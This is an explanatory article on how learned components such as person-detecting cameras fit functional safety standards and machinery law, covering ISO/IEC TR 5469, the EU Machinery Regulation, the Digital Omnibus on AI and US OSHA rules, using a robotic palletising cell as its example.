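Manufacturers find the hardware failure rate of a gate switch by running many switches until they wear out, not by testing one for 3 million hours in a single cell. The switch's design is also simple enough to check directly. A network, however, can miss a person even when all the hardware works. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, defines this kind of failure as systematic, meaning that it has a definite cause that can be removed only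 by changing the design or some other relevant factor, such as a procedure.

Engineers normally prevent systematic failures by writing an exact specification and checking the software against it. A learned function often has no such specification, because the training data determine what it does. For example, nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a person. ISO/IEC also lists the limited coverage of tests, the difficulty of separating one behaviour from the rest, and drift over time as obstacles to verification. Large numbers of tests are so important for learned components because engineers mostly cannot inspect the design, which is the usual alternative.

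### How TR 5469 sorts the uses of AI

TR 5469 suggests classifying each use of AI by how it affects safety. The examples in the right-hand column apply its levels to the palletising cell.

| Level | Use of AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automated decisions | A camera system that stops the arm when it detects a person |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A program that diagnoses faults in the safety controller |
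| B1 | Only in development, but the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that writes the safety program |
| B2 | Only in development, and the function makes no automated decisions | A tool that helps to develop a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller that often triggers protective stops |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | A learned controller that cannot affect the safety controller |

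A learned task controller can belong to level C or level D, depending on how it behaves. ISO/IEC gives the example of an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Controllers that have come to rely on their shield do this. One type of single-channel safety system has to test itself at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed. For a gate that opens three times an hour, that is at least 300 tests an hour. If a learned controller triggered the same system once per box, at 600 boxes an hour, the system would need at least 60,000 tests an hour, or about 17 a second.

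A second scale describes the technology itself. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods to compensate. Class III covers AI for which they cannot identify such methods. A small model based on well-understood physics might reach Class I, while a neural network that recognises people probably belongs to Class II at best.

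The report is guidance and contains no requirements that a manufacturer could certify a product against. It notes that the mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid its use. A successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to help fill the gap. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. The series covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. The series is not finished. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, shows a committee draft on which voting closed in April 2026.

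### Letting the camera stop but not start

A detector too unreliable to replace a safeguard can still be a useful addition to one. Suppose the palletising cell keeps its fence, interlock and reset button, and engineers add a trained camera that can block a restart but never cause one. If it misses one person in 100, it still blocks 99 of every 100 restarts attempted with someone inside. If it falsely detects a person at one reset in 50, then at 24 resets per shift it causes a false alarm about every second shift. ISO/IEC places AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction in level C if its failure is not critical to reaching an acceptable risk.

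The camera stays in level C only if people don't come to depend on it. If workers stop checking the cell before pressing reset because the camera has always caught mistakes, that check no longer protects the one person in 100 whom the camera misses. A manufacturer could reduce this danger by requiring the worker to confirm the check before the camera shows its result.

### What the EU will require from January 2027

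Machines sold in the EU must meet legal safety requirements. The manufacturer declares that they do and, for most machines, carries out the assessment itself. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and is the first version of these rules to deal explicitly with machine learning.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that always need assessment by a third party. They include vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated fixing tools, and safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Another category covers machines with such a system built in, but only that system then needs third-party assessment. The third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a national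 government has authorised to assess products. It may examine a specimen of the design, a single machine, or the manufacturer's quality system.

A learned controller that only chooses how to stack boxes falls outside these categories because it doesn't ensure a safety function. Its manufacturer can use a fence and safety-rated limits to meet the Regulation's rule about the defined task and movement space. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to keep learned components out of the safety system. If a humanoid's safe stop depends on its learned balancing software, that software would probably need assessment by a notified body, though this is an inference from the Regulation's wording.

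The law also covers learned machines after they are sold. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, an overview from the European farm machinery industry, explains that the manufacturer's risk assessment must consider how a self-evolving machine will behave once it is on the market. Software that carries out a safety function must also store data each time it makes a decision, and manufacturers must make it possible to keep these data for a year. The data could help investigators find out whether a detector had registered the person, which is missing from most of the accident records discussed earlier.

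### Is a frozen network self-evolving?

Most trained detectors stop learning before installation. Every copy then has the same parameters and gives the same result for the same image. Such a detector isn't evolving in the ordinary sense of the word, so one could argue that the compulsory assessment applies only to systems that continue to learn in the factory.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues the opposite. It counts the training itself as the evolution and says the unpredictability that concerns regulators remains when training ends. It concludes that most machine-learning components in machinery will probably have to meet the stricter requirements. Intertek sells assessments and so has an interest in the broader reading, but the statistical problem supports its argument. A frozen network that misses people behind boxes is hardly easier to verify than one that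 still learns, although it won't change after the test.

The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that will cover AI, but its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes of a meeting in April, confirms that the guide will not be binding. The dispute may therefore last until a court settles it or legislators change the wording.

At present, the answer may not affect who must assess a camera that detects people. A second list of risky products in the Regulation includes protective devices designed to detect people, whether or not they use machine learning. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet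 the legal requirements they cover. As long as no harmonised standard covers learned detectors, their manufacturers need a notified body under either reading. Once a suitable standard exists, the narrower reading would let them assess frozen detectors themselves.

According to the European Commission, a product's existing certificate under the old Directive stays valid until it expires, but it doesn't cover the new requirements. If those requirements apply, the manufacturer can get a supplementary certificate for AI safety, for protection against tampering with software and data, or for both.

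Certification may still not allow a manufacturer to replace a fence with a detector, because even a perfect detector could not replace a physical guard where the law requires one. At the April meeting, France pointed out that the draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine design, would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards aren't practical. France thought this conflicted with the Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. Some participants argued that guards shouldn't be the only acceptable solution, but the group agreed that the draft needed to be aligned with the Regulation.

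### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including those that are safety components of products that need third-party assessment. It would have applied to many components that the Machinery Regulation already covers, so a learned camera system would have had to satisfy both laws.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to products in Section B. Only a few of its provisions do, such as the rule that determines which systems are high-risk.

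The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that a law empowers it to adopt. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council of member states each have at least two months to object to a draft, so the Commission has to finish well before that date to give manufacturers time to prepare.

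Between January 2027 and August 2028, a learned safety component will therefore need a notified body's approval but may not have to meet these more detailed AI requirements. The move to Section B caused only part of this gap. The AI Act's duties for AI in products were originally due in August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them by a year for other products too.

The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The European Union explains that systems meant solely for automation or performance optimisation don't fulfil a safety function. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. If the palletising cell had no separate safety controller, a bad command from the learned task controller could injure someone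 directly, so the task controller might count as a safety component. An independent protective stop strengthens the argument that the task controller isn't a safety component.

The definition fits less well with the extra camera that can only block restarts. Engineers may place it in level C of TR 5469 because the cell is acceptably safe without it. But its purpose is to protect people, so the law would probably treat it as a safety component and require a notified body. A manufacturer might then decide that a useful but optional safeguard isn't worth the expense, which would leave the cell slightly more dangerous. The delegated acts could avoid this by setting lighter requirements for components that can only add stops, although they could not remove the notified body requirement.

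### One set of rules or two?

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the argument for the change. A manufacturer of an anti-collision device or a camera system that detects people could face overlapping requirements, and different interpretations of them, if both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation applied. Under a single law, the manufacturer should not have to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation.

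This argument is partly overstated, because the AI Act required manufacturers of such products to follow the procedure in the product law and include the AI requirements in it, not to carry out two separate assessments. They could also integrate the AI risk assessment into their existing one, as the European Union notes. The duplication was mostly in the rules around the assessment, such as two sets of standards, two ways of authorising notified bodies and possibly two authorities asking questions about the same camera. That can still be a considerable burden for a small manufacturer.

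The change was not in the original plan. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, describes it as an amendment presented at short notice that remained contentious for a long time. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the whole Omnibus was adopted in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Omnibus also contained popular measures, such as a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent, so the vote is weak evidence of support for the machinery amendment.

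The European Trade Union Confederation has opposed the EU's recent omnibus laws as deregulation, and for machinery the text of the Omnibus gives this objection some support. Under the AI Act, employers who use a high-risk system at work must tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand, follow the instructions for use, and stop using the system if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Article 26 sets out these duties, but the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. The Machinery Regulation is also poorly suited to them because it mainly addresses manufacturers and sellers.

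Workers would keep some of these rights, because EU workplace safety law separately requires employers to consult them about the health and safety effects of new technology and to provide safe equipment. But workers consulted under this general duty may not learn that the device meant to stop the robot arm is a neural network with a known weakness.

Systems that monitor and evaluate workers, or allocate tasks based on their behaviour, remain directly under the AI Act, and its duties for them apply from 2 December 2027. A warehouse could therefore have to inform workers under the AI Act about the program that measures their pick rate, while a different law sets the rules for the learned detector on its robots.

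How much protection the move removes depends mainly on delegated acts that the Commission has not yet written. EUROGIP also says the result will depend on the content of those acts, and that the aim is to reorganise the obligations without abolishing them.

### Does the 2025 robot standard carry over?

ISO 10218:2025, the robot standard, became a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, but under the old Directive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the Directive's list of harmonised standards, along with the 2024 standard on safety distances, a new edition of the interlock standard and a standard for palletisers. The same decision repeals the list on 20 January 2027, when the Directive ends, so the new entries give manufacturers a presumption of conformity for only four and a half months.

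The Commission has to list the standard again under the Machinery Regulation. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that a first list should appear before the end of the year and include the vast majority of the standards now in force. Committees have been comparing each standard with the new legal requirements. Where they find a gap, the Commission can list the standard with a restriction, so that following it gives no presumption of conformity on that point.

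The robot standard will therefore probably be on the list, but with restrictions that matter for learned safety components. The European Commission said restrictions might be necessary for AI safety, and in October it showed sample restrictions for a standard on rubber-processing machines. According to IBF Solutions, one concerned the Regulation's section on the safety and reliability of control systems, which also contains the requirements for self-evolving behaviour. With such a restriction, a manufacturer of a fenced robot could still use the standard for its stops, speeds and distances, but would need other evidence for a trained detector.

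That evidence will be hard to assemble at first. The Commission asked for new standards on self-evolving machinery and safety components by 20 January 2026, and IBF Solutions reports that the standards bodies did not finish all of the work in time. Under the Omnibus, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but those are late too, which was one reason for postponing the Act's duties. A learned component can still be legal without a standard, but the manufacturer and the notified body have to agree on what counts as sufficient proof, and another notified body might ask for something different.

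The Commission can also change the list of products that need third-party assessment, and has commissioned a study of accident data on high-risk machinery to help it decide whether to do so. At the April meeting, participants asked the researchers to establish whether the machine itself was at fault in each accident. The Commission acknowledged that national data were inconsistent and lacked detail, so the study may be unable to show whether learned components cause more accidents than conventional ones.

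### The United States

The United States regulates robot safety mainly through employers. OSHA has no rule specifically for industrial robots and does not approve them before sale, so a company could connect a trained detector to a protective stop without asking OSHA. OSHA would usually get involved only through an inspection, a complaint or an accident.

It can then apply general rules, such as those requiring employers to guard dangerous machine parts and to lock out a machine before servicing if it could start unexpectedly. The lockout rule has an exception for minor servicing during normal production, as long as the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and other measures protect the worker effectively. Clearing a jam in the palletising cell might qualify. An employer might argue that a learned camera system provides that protection, but would have to show that it is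 effective, which raises the problem of 3 million hours again.

Where no specific rule applies, OSHA can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. To win a contested case, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. Recognition is easier to prove for an open gate than for a detector that misses people in one unusual posture, because nobody may have known about that weakness before the accident. In the Washington State case about Amazon's pace of work, described earlier, the regulator failed to establish even that a hazard existed.

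ANSI/A3 R15.06 makes such cases easier because OSHA can cite it as evidence that the industry knows about a hazard and has a remedy. The standard is the American version of ISO 10218, and its 2025 edition adopts the new international text. It is voluntary unless a contract or a local rule requires it. It helps less in cases involving learned detectors, because the international text was not written for them. Injured employees may also sue the company that made the robot or the detector, since workers' compensation laws generally prevent them from suing their employer.

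A legal requirement for independent approval can keep a technology out of use if no organisation is ready to give that approval. In 1988 the US regulator OSHA allowed mechanical presses to start a stroke automatically once a light curtain detected that the operator's hands were out of the way, provided that an independent organisation had validated the system. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, it found that no organisation had come forward to do the validation, so factories were not using the method. The EU's rules for learned safety components could have the same effect if notified bodies have no agreed way to assess those components.
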